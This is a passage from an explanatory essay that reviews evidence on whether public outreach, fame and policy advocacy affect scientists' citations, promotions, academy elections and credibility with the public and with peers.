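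The oldest study on that list, by the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues, used a 1978 strike at the *New York Times* to get around the problem. During the strike, the *Times* kept preparing an edition for its archive but did not sell it, so journalists were still choosing medical papers to write about but readers weren't seeing the articles. Papers that the *Times* covered in normal periods received more citations than similar papers it ignored. Those it covered during the strike did not, which suggests that the extra citations came at least partly from publicity and not only from journalists choosing good papers. But the strike lasted only about three months, and doctors in 1978 had fewer other ways to hear about a new paper than they do now.

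Citations are linked more weakly and less consistently to mentions on Twitter. *#OrthoTwitter*, which covers 4,224 papers in orthopedic surgery from 2018, reports a correlation with citations of 0.25 for Twitter mentions and 0.21 for mentions in the mainstream media, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Association of Non-traditional Indicators of Readers’ Engagement With Traditional Dissemination Metrics* covers COVID-19 papers in five medical journals and reports correlations between citations and Twitter mentions from 0.12 in one specialist journal to 0.47 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Analysis of the Highest Altmetrics-scored Articles in Emergency Medicine Journals* found no correlation between citations and a combined score for online attention. Stefanie Haustein and colleagues found no correlation between citations and Twitter mentions in 1.4 million papers from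 2010 to 2012.

An experiment can give better evidence than any of these, because the investigator decides at random which papers to publicize. Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later*, randomly selected articles to promote from those the *International Journal of Public Health* had published between December 2012 and December 2014. Promotion did not increase downloads or citations at first, and there was still no difference after at least two more years. Betz, Giordano and colleagues, in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, also found no significant gain in citations after about a year, though the promoted papers attracted more attention online.

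Unlike other trials, a 2021 trial by Jessica Luc and colleagues reported that tweeting about thoracic surgery papers brought them more citations within a year. But the trial was small, and a network of surgeons did the tweeting, so the extra readers were probably other surgeons. All these trials tested a few posts about a paper, which is much less publicity than a *New York Times* article, let alone a television series.

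The French scientists who worked with the press had an annual h-index of 0.82, against 0.70 for the others, a difference of 17 percent. A researcher's total citations tend to rise roughly with the square of the h-index, so publicity would have had to add about 37 percent more citations across the whole career to account for the gap. Most researchers spend only a little of their career in the news, so publicity probably accounts for some of the gap, but it would be surprising if it accounted for all of it. Publicity also can't directly explain why popularizers publish slightly more papers.

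### Before and after

Following the same people before and after they become visible is a better way to learn how fame affects research. *Scientists Popularizing Science* (Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues, 2013) came closest to this by studying the speakers in 1,202 TED talks, short filmed lectures that often reach large audiences online. The 206 academics among them were already successful. Of the 183 whose rank could be found, 73 percent were full professors, and 77 percent of the academics were cited more than average for their field.

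Sugimoto and colleagues then calculated, for 78 of these academics, what share of each person's citations came in each year around the first talk. For the 28 who spoke in 2008, the typical share was 6.6 percent in the year before the talk and 6.8 percent in the year after. For the 32 who spoke in 2009, it rose from 7.0 to 8.5 percent, then fell to 7.4. Only the 18 who spoke in 2007 saw a large rise, to 14.2 percent four years later, and their citations had already been rising before they spoke. The researchers concluded that the talks had no apparent effect on citations, but noted that a benefit from publicity might have canceled out a loss from colleagues' suspicion.

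However, citations are a poor measure of whether someone has stopped doing research. Most citations in the two or three years after a talk go to papers written before it. A speaker who gave up research right after the talk would keep being cited for years, and her h-index would never fall.

No study yet shows how scientists' output changes after they become well known, compared with that of similar colleagues who stay obscure. A scientist who dropped from four papers a year to three after her first television series would still publish more than the CNRS average of 2.28, so she would count as evidence in every survey described here that popularizing does no harm.

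The comparison with obscure colleagues is necessary because output can change for reasons other than fame. Scientists often become famous just after their best work, and might have become less productive anyway. A study could compare scientists whom a broadcaster chose to present a series with those it nearly chose, but it would need to separate each scientist's own papers from her team's. The CNRS may already have much of the data for a simpler study, because its researchers report their activities every year. An investigator could identify those who began to appear in the press in a given year and count their publications over the next ten years.

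## Whether popularizing harms grants, promotions and honours

A scientist who keeps publishing good work may still lose a grant, a promotion or a place in an academy because she is well known. Most of the evidence for this is scientists' testimony about one another. Personnel records are much harder to obtain, but Jensen and colleagues had them for the CNRS, and those records are more encouraging than the testimony.

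### What scientists say their colleagues think

The most quoted figure comes from the Royal Society's *Science Communication* (2006), a survey conducted with the Wellcome Trust and the research councils. Times Higher Education reported that a fifth of the 1,485 research scientists surveyed agreed that colleagues think less well of scientists who engage with the public. The newspaper concluded that scientists see such work as "bad for their careers and frowned on by their peers", which is a strong conclusion given that four-fifths did not agree with the statement.

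The question was also about other people's opinions. A scientist who admires popularizers would agree with the statement if she thought her colleagues didn't admire them, and one outspoken professor could persuade a whole department that popularizers are unwelcome.

*How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, by Elaine Howard Ecklund, Sarah James and Anne Lincoln, draws on interviews with 97 biologists and physicists randomly sampled from the twenty top-ranked American graduate programs in each subject. An assistant professor of biology said that "people look down on the popularizer", and added that she thought this a big mistake. If many biologists privately agree with her, they may all be going along with a contempt that few of them feel. But the contempt is real, since some interviewees denounced Sagan themselves. Others wanted a new national figure to lead public outreach,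 and one physicist suggested "someone like a Nobel laureate".

Most of the complaints in these interviews were about neglect rather than punishment. About 31 percent blamed universities for poor outreach, mainly because universities reward research above everything else and don't train scientists for other work, and 37 percent blamed scientists themselves, often for explaining things badly. The harshest story came from a physics graduate student who hoped to teach at a community college. He thought he had to hide this until he had his doctorate, because mentors who knew would stop giving him time and resources. They would have been penalizing him for planning to leave research, which is closer to the worry of Sean Carroll's tenure committee than to resentment of fame.

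Fear of colleagues doesn't seem to be the main reason scientists avoid the public. In the Royal Society survey, 45 percent said they would like to do more public engagement, and 64 percent said the need to spend more time on research prevented them from doing more. Jensen and colleagues cite a British study by Ellen Poliakoff and Thomas Webb, which found that even a lack of time or of career recognition mattered little. Academics who stayed away had usually not taken part before, disliked the idea, doubted their skills, or believed their colleagues didn't do it either. The two results may differ because lack of time is an easy reason to give on a questionnaire.

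The Royal Society also found more public engagement in departments with lower grades in the Research Assessment Exercise, the government's periodic rating of university research. This could help explain why some scientists think popularizing is for second-rate researchers, but it doesn't show that the popularizers within a department were its weaker members. Highly rated departments may have put more pressure on everyone to publish, and scientists told the investigators that the exercise discouraged communicating with the public.

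Surveys that ask scientists about their own experiences are more reassuring. Peters (2014), in *The Two Cultures*, summarized surveys of scientists in Europe, the Americas and Asia who had dealt with journalists. Many thought that appearing in the media had helped their careers, and very few thought that it had harmed them. Most said that their institutions had encouraged them, and they had heard hardly any criticism from colleagues or superiors. Peters (2013), in *Gap between science and media revisited*, found that most scientists regard answering journalists as a professional duty. *A Case Study in Serendipity* cites a five-country survey by Peters and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of scientists had had contact with the media in the previous three years, so it seems unlikely that most of them look down on colleagues for doing the same.

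The two sets of surveys are compatible, because people can believe in a stigma they have never experienced. Where they differ, the personal reports are better evidence about careers, but they can miss criticism made in private. Frans de Waal learned of his colleagues' complaints through friends, so a scientist who has heard no criticism may still have been criticized. Peters also notes that his summary covers routine dealings with journalists, not highly visible popularizers or controversial fields, which makes it weak evidence about what happened to Sagan.

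### What famous popularizers say

For an article in Scientific American, Martinez-Conde, Macknik and Powell contacted 190 scientists who were sought-after speakers, influential bloggers or best-selling authors, and 81 replied. Many said that popular work had helped their careers, others reported both good and bad effects, and some described mostly harm. The article does not give the number in each group.

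Even exact counts would leave a wide range, because 109 people did not answer. Suppose that 20 of the 81 who did, or 25 percent, had reported serious harm. The true figure would be 11 percent (20 of 190) if none of the others had been seriously harmed, and 68 percent (129 of 190) if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to say whether 25 percent would be too high or too low. People with a grievance have more reason to reply, which would push the figure up. But the investigators wrote only to active scientists who still appeared in public, so they would have missed anyone who had lost a job over their public work or had given it up after a few bad reviews.

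Testimony is better than surveys at showing how a penalty works. A scientist can report that reviewers mentioned their publicity in comments, which a survey can't show. One such account is enough to prove that this happens, but accounts from volunteers can't prove how often, however many there are.

In the most striking testimony, a researcher told Martinez-Conde that after the international media covered one of his papers, "all my grants got rejected with terrible comments", 25 by his count. The blog post *The “Carl Sagan effect”* (2018) reproduces the passage from her 2016 article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The researcher is almost certainly the man whom Scientific American called Roger Smith, since in both accounts he turned down a second TED talk.

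When funders support one proposal in five, four rejections in a row are common, but 25 would be very unusual. If each proposal had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance of all 25 being rejected would be about 0.4 percent (0.8^25). Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation unless his odds were much worse than one in five. With a 10 percent chance each time, all 25 would be rejected about 7 percent of the time.

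The proposals were probably not independent, however. Scientists revise rejected applications and send them elsewhere, often to the same small group of specialists, so one unpopular idea could account for many of the 25. The researcher's case also drew attention because it was extreme. If each of the 190 scientists had submitted 25 proposals with a 20 percent chance of success, there would be an even chance that at least one would have them all rejected. Most presumably submitted far fewer, so this only partly explains his record. His best evidence is still the reviewers' comments about his "overexposed" work and the sudden change after the coverage. He probably lost some of the grants because of his fame, but nobody can say how many.

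### Promotion at the CNRS

Personnel records avoid these problems because they also include people without grievances. The CNRS researchers whose publications Jensen and colleagues studied hold permanent posts, and their main promotion is from *chargé de recherche* to *directeur de recherche*, a senior position they have to apply for. From 2004 to 2006, 179 of the 586 candidates in the sample for the first grade of director succeeded (31 percent).

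Jensen and colleagues used another regression to estimate how popularizing affected a candidate's chances of promotion. In the calculation, a candidate who had popularized at least once in the three years competes against one who had not, but who was of the same sex, age and subfield and had the same h-index.

Popularizing had a coefficient of 0.4 in this logit model, meaning that it raised the logarithm of the odds of promotion by 0.4. Dividing a logit coefficient by four gives the largest difference that the characteristic can make to the probability, so popularizing raised the chance of promotion by at most 10 percentage points. One extra point on the h-index had a coefficient of 0.13 and raised the chance by at most about 3 percentage points, so having popularized helped about as much as three extra h-index points.

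The percentage-point increase is largest for a candidate who would have an even chance without popularizing. A candidate with a 30 percent chance without popularizing would have a 39 percent chance with it. Teaching had a coefficient of 0.79, nearly twice that of popularizing.

The effect of popularizing is only weakly significant. If popularizing made no difference, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero in 5 to 10 samples out of 100. Most researchers require fewer than 5, so Jensen and colleagues could not confidently claim a reward. But their result is fairly strong evidence against a penalty. The margin of error implied by that significance level runs from slightly below zero to around 0.9, which is consistent with a sizeable benefit but with a loss of only about 2 percentage points. For the next promotion, to a higher grade of director, 67 of 376 candidates succeeded, and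 popularizing made no significant difference.

The results vary a good deal by field.

| Field | Coefficient for popularizing | Largest effect on the chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 0.91 | +23 points |
| Chemistry | 0.38 | +10 points |
| Engineering | 0.07 | +2 points |
| Physics | 0.01 | none |
| Earth sciences and astrophysics | −0.82 | −21 points |

The table gives only weak support to Jared Diamond's view that evolutionary biology and medicine accept popularizers while astronomy does not. Only the figure for the life sciences is statistically significant, and even that result is not secure, because when an investigator tests five fields, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Sagan's field, the earth sciences and astrophysics, has the only negative figure, and it is large. But the field made up a tenth of the researchers in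 the sample, so it probably had only about 60 candidates, too few to distinguish a heavy penalty from chance. Chemistry, which Diamond also thought hostile, has a positive figure.

Timing is also a problem, because the records of popular work cover the same three years as the promotions. Someone promoted to director in 2004 might have given her first public lecture in 2005 because of her new position. Senior researchers do more public work, and this alone would make popularizing seem to help promotion. Popularizers may also work harder. Scientific American reports that in Bentley and Kyvik's survey they worked 49.3 hours a week, compared with 47.8 for their colleagues. If promotion committees rewarded this extra work and the h-index didn't fully capture it, the reward could have hidden a penalty for popularizing.

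The committees may also have hardly noticed popular work. The application form for the senior post gave candidates nine lines to summarize twenty years of it, and so short a summary was unlikely to impress or annoy a committee much. In 2005 the director of the CNRS wrote to its scientists insisting that evaluators value popularization as much as scientific work, and the organisation admitted in its long-term plan that it did not adequately acknowledge scientists who popularized.

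The CNRS figures mostly describe people who gave a few talks. Only about 6 percent of the scientists in the sample had been on radio or television, which would be some 35 of the 586 candidates, so the figures provide little evidence about celebrities. The figures also leave out hiring, where a department worried by a candidate's fame can pass them over without giving a reason. They are still good evidence that ordinary popular work did not hold back permanent staff at one French institution, which is what most scientists who talk to the public would want to know.

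### Susan Greenfield and the popularizers who were elected

When the scientist is a celebrity, people usually cite elections to academies as evidence. The closest British equivalent to Sagan's case is that of Susan Greenfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who studies diseases such as Alzheimer's. By 2004 she had presented a BBC television series on the brain, directed the Royal Institution, a London body famous for its public lectures, and joined the House of Lords. Early that year newspapers reported that she was a candidate for fellowship of the Royal Society, and unnamed fellows told reporters that her research wasn't good enough. The society did not elect her.

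The case closely resembles Sagan's in 1992. The society had already given Greenfield its Michael Faraday Prize, for communicating science to the public, in 1998. Each scientist's academy honoured their popular work but did not elect them, although Sagan's rejection came before his honour. Greenfield's opponents criticized her research, and her supporters suspected snobbery, sexism or both. In both cases, the public learned of the dispute only because people broke the confidentiality of the proceedings.

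But the Royal Society turns down most of its candidates in any year, and nearly all of them are obscure. To show that fame kept Greenfield out, one would need evidence that an unknown neuroscientist with the same publications would have been elected, and nobody has published that comparison. The leak is better evidence of fame's effect than the result, because fellows don't usually brief newspapers against a candidate nobody has heard of. Greenfield's fame made fellows more willing to fight over her candidacy, just as Sagan's brought him closer scrutiny than other nominees received.

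Four other well-known popularizers succeeded, but their cases differ in how much they prove.

| Scientist | Academy and result | Public work before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Diamond | US National Academy of Sciences, elected 1979 | Little; his best-selling books came in the 1990s |
| Stephen Jay Gould | US National Academy of Sciences, elected 1989 | A monthly magazine column since 1974 and several popular books |
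| Carl Sagan | US National Academy of Sciences, rejected 1992 | *Cosmos*, *The Tonight Show* and the nuclear winter campaign |
| Richard Dawkins | Royal Society, elected 2001 | *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and later popular books |
| Susan Greenfield | Royal Society, not elected in 2004 | A television series and the Royal Institution |
| Brian Cox | Royal Society, elected 2016 | *Wonders of the Solar System* (2010) and other television series |

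Diamond should not be on a list of popularizers who escaped the penalty. The academy elected him for his work in physiology and ecology, when few people outside science knew his name, so his election is not evidence that members tolerate fame.

Gould is the best counterexample to the idea that the academy shuts out popular writers. When it elected him, three years before it rejected Sagan, he had been famous for about a decade and was outspoken in public controversies. He had also proposed an important theory with Niles Eldredge in 1972, punctuated equilibrium, which holds that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. But he worked in evolutionary biology, which Diamond considered tolerant, and he popularized mainly through writing, so members who disliked *Cosmos* may not have objected to his essays.

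Dawkins was elected to the Royal Society 25 years after *The Selfish Gene* was published. His fame could have delayed his election or been the reason for it. The case is also hard to interpret because biologists used the book's arguments in their own work, so his most famous popular book was also part of his scientific contribution.

Cox, a particle physicist at the University of Manchester, most resembles Sagan because he became famous by presenting television series about the universe. The Royal Society elected him only six years after the first of his *Wonders* series. It had already given him the Faraday Prize in 2012 and later a professorship for public engagement. The society seems to have valued his television work highly. This suggests that attitudes in Britain had softened since Greenfield's candidacy, although differences in the panel, field and candidate could also explain the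 result.

A list of famous popularizers who were elected or rejected cannot give a rate. Suppose that over some decades an academy considers 50 famous popularizers with strong research records, and that it elects one in five comparable scientists who are not famous. If it treats the popularizers fairly, it will elect about 10 of them and reject 40. If fame halves their chances, it will elect about 5 and reject 45. In either case, writers could find four famous members to cite as evidence of fairness, or two famous rejects to cite as evidence of prejudice. Telling the two cases apart would require the results for all 50 candidates, but academies make only their elections public, and a rejection becomes known only if somebody leaks it.

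Gould, Dawkins and Cox were all famous when they were elected, so the strongest form of the prejudice view, that fame bars scientists from election, is wrong. The list doesn't show whether they had to do better research, wait longer or work in a more receptive field than their less famous colleagues.

### Who would pay most

Any penalty for popularizing should hurt most when a scientist's job depends on a single vote, which is apparently why some successful popularizers advise junior colleagues to wait for tenure. In the American interviews, however, 71 percent of untenured professors did outreach, about the same as the 69 percent of tenured professors. Only a third of postdoctoral researchers, who must soon find a permanent post, did any. The sample was small enough that the differences between career stages could be due to chance.

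*University scientists' willingness to participate in public engagement*, a review from November 2025, finds mixed evidence on age. Some studies suggest that early-career scientists are leading the push for public engagement, while later-career scientists do more of it. Early-career scientists may be holding back out of caution, but the gap could also arise because established scientists receive more invitations.

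Recent accounts of tenure mostly describe indifference to outreach. In *Public engagement*, a 2022 study based on focus groups, American professors called outreach "icing on the cake" and said that it didn't decide promotions. Public universities in the United States commonly judge candidates on research, teaching and service, and outreach counts as service, along with committee work. One participant reported knowing how a publication would affect a tenure file, but not how public engagement would. That uncertainty gives candidates facing a deadline a good reason to write another paper, even if nobody on the committee objects to popularizers.

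*Benefits of public engagement in research and barriers to participation*, a British survey published in January 2026, found the same complaint. Lack of academic credit most affected lecturers and senior lecturers, who have to meet targets for probation and promotion. The British government plans to base 25 percent of its 2029 research assessment on engagement and impact, whereas the exercise that scientists complained about in 2006 discouraged communication. According to the paper, the change will probably not help much with school visits or science festivals, because in medicine and the life sciences universities usually submit cases about effects on policy, industry or clinical practice.

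*Science that speaks* (2025), an article for physiologists, mentions reports of junior researchers whose seniors warned them against writing for popular outlets. But *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator* cites studies in which scientists expected publicity to improve their reputation and attract funding and talented staff. A young researcher can reasonably believe that her head of department would disapprove of a magazine article and that it might still bring her a collaborator.

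Any penalty for outreach would affect women more than men, because women do more of it. In Ecklund's sample, 72 percent of women and 43 percent of men took part. The gap was widest in biology, at 69 percent against 32. Even if committees penalized every popularizer equally, women would be penalized about 1.7 times as often as men. CNRS women were also somewhat more likely to popularize than men of the same age, rank and field. But men were no more likely than women to win promotion when other characteristics were equal, so there is no sign that popularizing put CNRS women at a disadvantage.

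Much of the outreach in the American interviews involved schoolchildren, which does not make scientists famous. These women are more likely to lose research time than standing among their peers. If a department gives no credit for outreach, the people who do the most of it give up the most research hours without reward, regardless of what their colleagues think of them.

Scientists from minorities face an extra difficulty because, as Lucianne Walkowicz pointed out, their universities may press them to be visible. White colleagues can more easily decline interviews to avoid looking unserious. Raychelle Burks, a Black chemist who was then an assistant professor in Texas, joked to Scientific American that journalists seemed to find her by searching for "minority scientist". She welcomed the opportunities but wondered whether reporters wanted her expertise or only a person of color.

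None of this evidence shows whether committees dislike popularizers or are merely indifferent to them. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which professors rated applications that were identical except that half mentioned a television series. *Academics’ Attitudes Toward Engaging in Public Discussions* used an experiment to learn which conditions make academics willing to take part themselves, so it can't show how they would rate a colleague who did. The rating experiment would also have to include men and women, and both junior and senior candidates, because a committee might admire a television series on a professor's record but worry about one on a postdoctoral researcher's.

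## Whether advocacy costs a scientist more than explaining science

The CNRS records suggest that ordinary popular work does a career little harm, but they don't separate explanation from advocacy. Calling for a new law might harm a scientist more than explaining her results. She could lose credibility with the public, standing among her peers, or both. Most experiments have tested only members of the public, presumably because they are much easier to recruit than professors.

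### A fictional climate scientist

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six versions of the post, which ranged from information to open advocacy. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding, such as the rise of carbon dioxide past 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without specifying what kind, or argued for a particular policy.

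Kotcher's team published the results in 2017. A team member wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Wilson was as credible when he called for action, or for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, as when he only described the evidence. The credibility of scientists in general did not suffer either. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The team suspected that people were reacting to the policy and not to a scientist recommending one.

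This was a mild test, because participants saw a post about an interview rather than the interview itself, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, who may have more freedom to advocate than other scientists. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as permission to say anything they like without thinking about the repercussions.

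### When the policy is unpopular

In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), Kotcher and several of the same colleagues then tested whether controversy explained the nuclear result. They gave 2,453 Americans an excerpt from a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the dangers. Others also read a call for a mild law, such as one requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants, or a stricter one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots. Participants gave Wilson an average rating of 5.77 on an eight-point scale.

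The table gives the change in his credibility compared with the article that only explained the dangers. The figures come from a *Correction* (2019) that Beall and colleagues published after finding errors in their data.

| Subject | Mild law | Controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

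Only the call for a flu shot mandate clearly lowered the scientist's credibility, by about 7 percent of the average rating. The mandate was also the most controversial of the laws in a pretest. Three of the calls for action, two on severe weather and the mild one on climate change, made him more credible than explanation alone did. Readers who have just learned of a danger may think better of a scientist who then proposes something sensible.

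Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. Those who thought he wanted to persuade people did not trust him less, and on flu and climate change they trusted him slightly more. Those who thought he wanted personal promotion trusted him less on all four subjects. The public therefore seems to share the suspicion behind the Sagan effect, that a visible scientist wants fame, but doesn't apply it to every scientist who takes a position. These are correlations, though, and people who already distrusted Wilson may have been more likely to assume he was promoting himself.

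Only about 206 people read each of the six posts in Kotcher's experiment. With groups of that size, an investigator would detect a drop in credibility as large as the one for the flu mandate about four times in five, but a drop half as large less than one time in three. The finding that coal policy did no harm to Wilson's credibility therefore rules out a large penalty but not a small one.

### Scientists who show their politics

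In *Politicized Scientists*, a working paper reissued in 2025, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied what 97,737 American academics posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. About 44 percent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users. The share was between 41 and 46 percent at every citation level, so there is no sign that scientists take up politics because their research is failing.

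They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists from 0 to 10. They randomly varied each scientist's sex, field, seniority and university, and showed the scientist's politics through a Twitter biography and a post. The neutral scientist wrote about Albert Einstein's American visa. The moderate Democrat, a "friend of the environment", wrote that Exxon's researchers had predicted global warming while the company cast doubt on it. The strong Democrat demanded reforms because the richest Black mothers and infants have worse health than the poorest white ones. The moderate Republican opposed cuts to police funding. The strong Republican named the party in the biography and attacked Joe Biden over abortion.

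On average, respondents found the neutral scientist the most credible, and credibility fell further the stronger the scientist's politics were, on either side. Their willingness to read an opinion piece by the scientist fell in the same order, by 42 percent for the strong Republican. A second experiment with 2,000 new respondents gave nearly the same results. These averages combine two audiences that reacted very differently.

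| Scientist's politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Democrats did not penalize Democratic scientists, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican scientist to a neutral one. Only the strong Republican scientist lost credibility with their own party. Respondents therefore mostly penalized scientists for supporting the other party rather than for being partisan.

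The strong Republican and strong Democratic profiles were probably not equally partisan, because the Republican declared a party and attacked the president, while the Democrat did neither. This explains the gap in their losses better than the makeup of the sample does. Somewhat more respondents were Democrats, but with equal numbers the Republican profile would still have lost about 36 percent and the Democratic one about 13 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that the public punishes right-wing scientists nearly four times as severely as left-wing ones.

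### How both results can be true

Dr. Wilson took a position on a policy but did not reveal his party. A reader may disagree with a scientist who wants to limit emissions from coal plants and still think he is giving an honest opinion about his subject. A party label gives the reader a reason to doubt everything else he says. The George Mason investigators warned that their results might not extend to partisan statements.

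The experiments also started from different baselines. Wilson's mildest post was already about climate change, and conservatives rated him less credible than other participants did, whatever he wrote. If the subject had already put them off, advocating a policy could have done little more to lower his credibility. The neutral scientist in the Twitter experiment wrote about Einstein, which offends hardly anyone. Kotcher therefore measured any credibility lost through advocacy beyond that lost through explanation, while Alabrese and colleagues measured the combined effect of the subject and the politics.

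In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues tested the effects of explaining research and of advocacy separately. Each respondent saw one economist who wrote about new research. When the research showed that certain policies had harmed migrants' health, Republicans found the economist 12 percent less credible than one who wrote about abstract theory. Calling the economist an "advocate for equality" in the biography lowered credibility by a further 5 percent, while "proud patriot" raised it by about as much. Democrats found the economist with the migrant research 8.6 percent more credible. Among Republicans, then, explaining an unwelcome result lowered credibility more than twice as much as the "advocate" label, so a scientist who avoids advocacy can still lose credibility by writing about such a subject.

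Respondents in the Twitter experiment rated scientists no differently when their field matched the subject of the post. This weakens a third possible explanation, expertise, which is that Wilson kept to his own field while many of the invented scientists on Twitter did not. The investigators had not designed the experiment to test this, and few respondents may have considered whether a professor of medicine is an expert on maternal and infant health. Still, there is little evidence that the public cares much whether scientists stay within their field, though scientists themselves care a great deal.

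### What the public says it wants

When asked in general terms, most people want scientists to speak up. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in which 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans said that climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. It also cites a larger survey, published in 2025, in which a majority in almost every country studied wanted scientists to take part in policymaking. However, respondents may be imagining scientists who agree with them. Republicans who want scientists to advise the government could still turn against the economist who studied migrants.

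In Cologna's 2021 survey, people also saw an advocate as less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more concerned for society. In January 2025, van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 people in the Netherlands one of two versions of an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version, he explained how plants cool a city. In the other, he told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found him credible in both, with average scores above 5 out of 7, and slightly more credible when he advocated, mainly because he seemed more sensitive.

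The difference may be due as much to the personal details as to the advocacy. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, but the advocacy still divided readers a little. Readers who were less worried about climate change found the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, while those who were more worried found him more credible. The advocacy also did not make readers with gardens feel more inclined to change them.

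### Protest and arrest

Marching or blocking a road is more dramatic than recommending a policy. Experiments on such protests have had conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

*Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* comes closest to comparing an advocate with a popularizer. In the first of its two experiments, 491 people read about climate scientists who did either conventional activism or public science communication. They thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people thought a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted that scientist's field less. Because the second experiment changed both the type of activism and the comparison, it isn't clear how much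 of the extra damage came from breaking the law and how much from appearing in public at all.

Two other experiments found no loss of credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a newspaper article about a protest against offshore drilling and varied whether an environmental scientist had joined or endorsed it. According to Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*, the scientist's involvement changed neither readers' support for the cause nor the credibility of environmental scientists. This was the largest of the protest experiments, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But every participant read about a protest, and readers may have overlooked the scientist's involvement.

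Ronald Friedman, a psychologist at the University at Albany, tested how an arrest affects a scientist's credibility among 303 psychology students in New York. As Reynolds (2024) describes in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*, the students read an article about dangerous heat waves and then learned that its author had been arrested for civil disobedience, had raised money for climate causes, or had only urged others to act. They found his research equally credible in all three cases, and those who read about the arrest believed more strongly in the danger. Perhaps they reasoned that a scientist wouldn't risk jail over something he doubted. But the students were mostly left-leaning or moderate, and an older or more conservative audience might have taken the arrest as proof of bias.

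The findings conflict less than they seem to, since a reader can think an activist scientist hypocritical and still believe the scientist's measurements. The worst result is the loss of trust in the whole field, because it harms colleagues who did not advocate and gives them a reason to object.

### What colleagues think

There is much less evidence about peers, and most of it covers what scientists say they believe or expect, not how they treat actual colleagues. Kotcher, who spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, the body that rejected Sagan, told Eos that scientific fields have "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy". He was well placed to see that pressure, but his impression from one institution doesn't show how often anyone loses a job because of it.

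Losing credibility with colleagues also differs from losing it with the public. *Advocacy*, the study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that only a scientist's peers can judge whether her research is objective. Members of the public who distrust an advocate ignore her advice, but a peer who distrusts her may also doubt her data and may review her next paper. Yet some of the scientists *Advocacy* quotes saw warning the public as a duty and as a way of defending science's credibility, so an advocate can gain standing with some colleagues by speaking out.

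Alabrese and colleagues came closest to measuring how advocacy affects a scientist's reputation. They surveyed 128 scientists in various countries, most of them at universities. On average, these scientists thought it acceptable to express political opinions on social media about subjects within their expertise but inappropriate to do so about others, and they believed their colleagues agreed. They expected a scientist's reputation to benefit slightly from speaking within their field and to suffer slightly from speaking outside it. By this norm, Sagan could warn about nuclear winter, but it is less clear that he could say how many warheads the superpowers should keep.

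The survey can't show whether scientists follow the norm when they judge someone. Only about 36 of the 128 respondents were faculty members, and none rated a real or hypothetical colleague. Respondents could say that expertise is what matters and still apply the rule mainly to opponents.

Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who judge sources for a living. The journalists rated a strong Republican scientist 33 percent less credible than a neutral one and a strong Democrat 5 percent less, the latter a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About 62 percent of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones marked down the Democrat instead. If professional training doesn't protect journalists from partisanship, it may not fully protect scientists either. Scientists can read the research themselves, but they often don't when it is outside their field.

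If scientists do react this way, the penalty for advocacy depends on a department's politics. Academics on Twitter tend to be moderately progressive, so a climate scientist who campaigns for emission cuts probably gets more sympathy from colleagues than one who campaigns against them. The second could lose more standing even if both are equally good scientists, which would violate Merton's rule that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it.

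Peers may also punish advocates because they overestimate the harm to science. Alabrese and colleagues told the 128 scientists that the public had given non-political scientists an average trust rating of 7.2 out of 10, and asked them to guess the rating for scientists who express political opinions. They guessed about 5, a fall of 30 percent, but the actual rating was about 6, a fall of 16.6 percent. Scientists who believe that outspoken colleagues damage public trust have a reason to resent them, even if they share their politics, and those who overestimate the damage will resent them more than the facts justify. Better information might reduce this resentment, unlike resentment that comes from jealousy.

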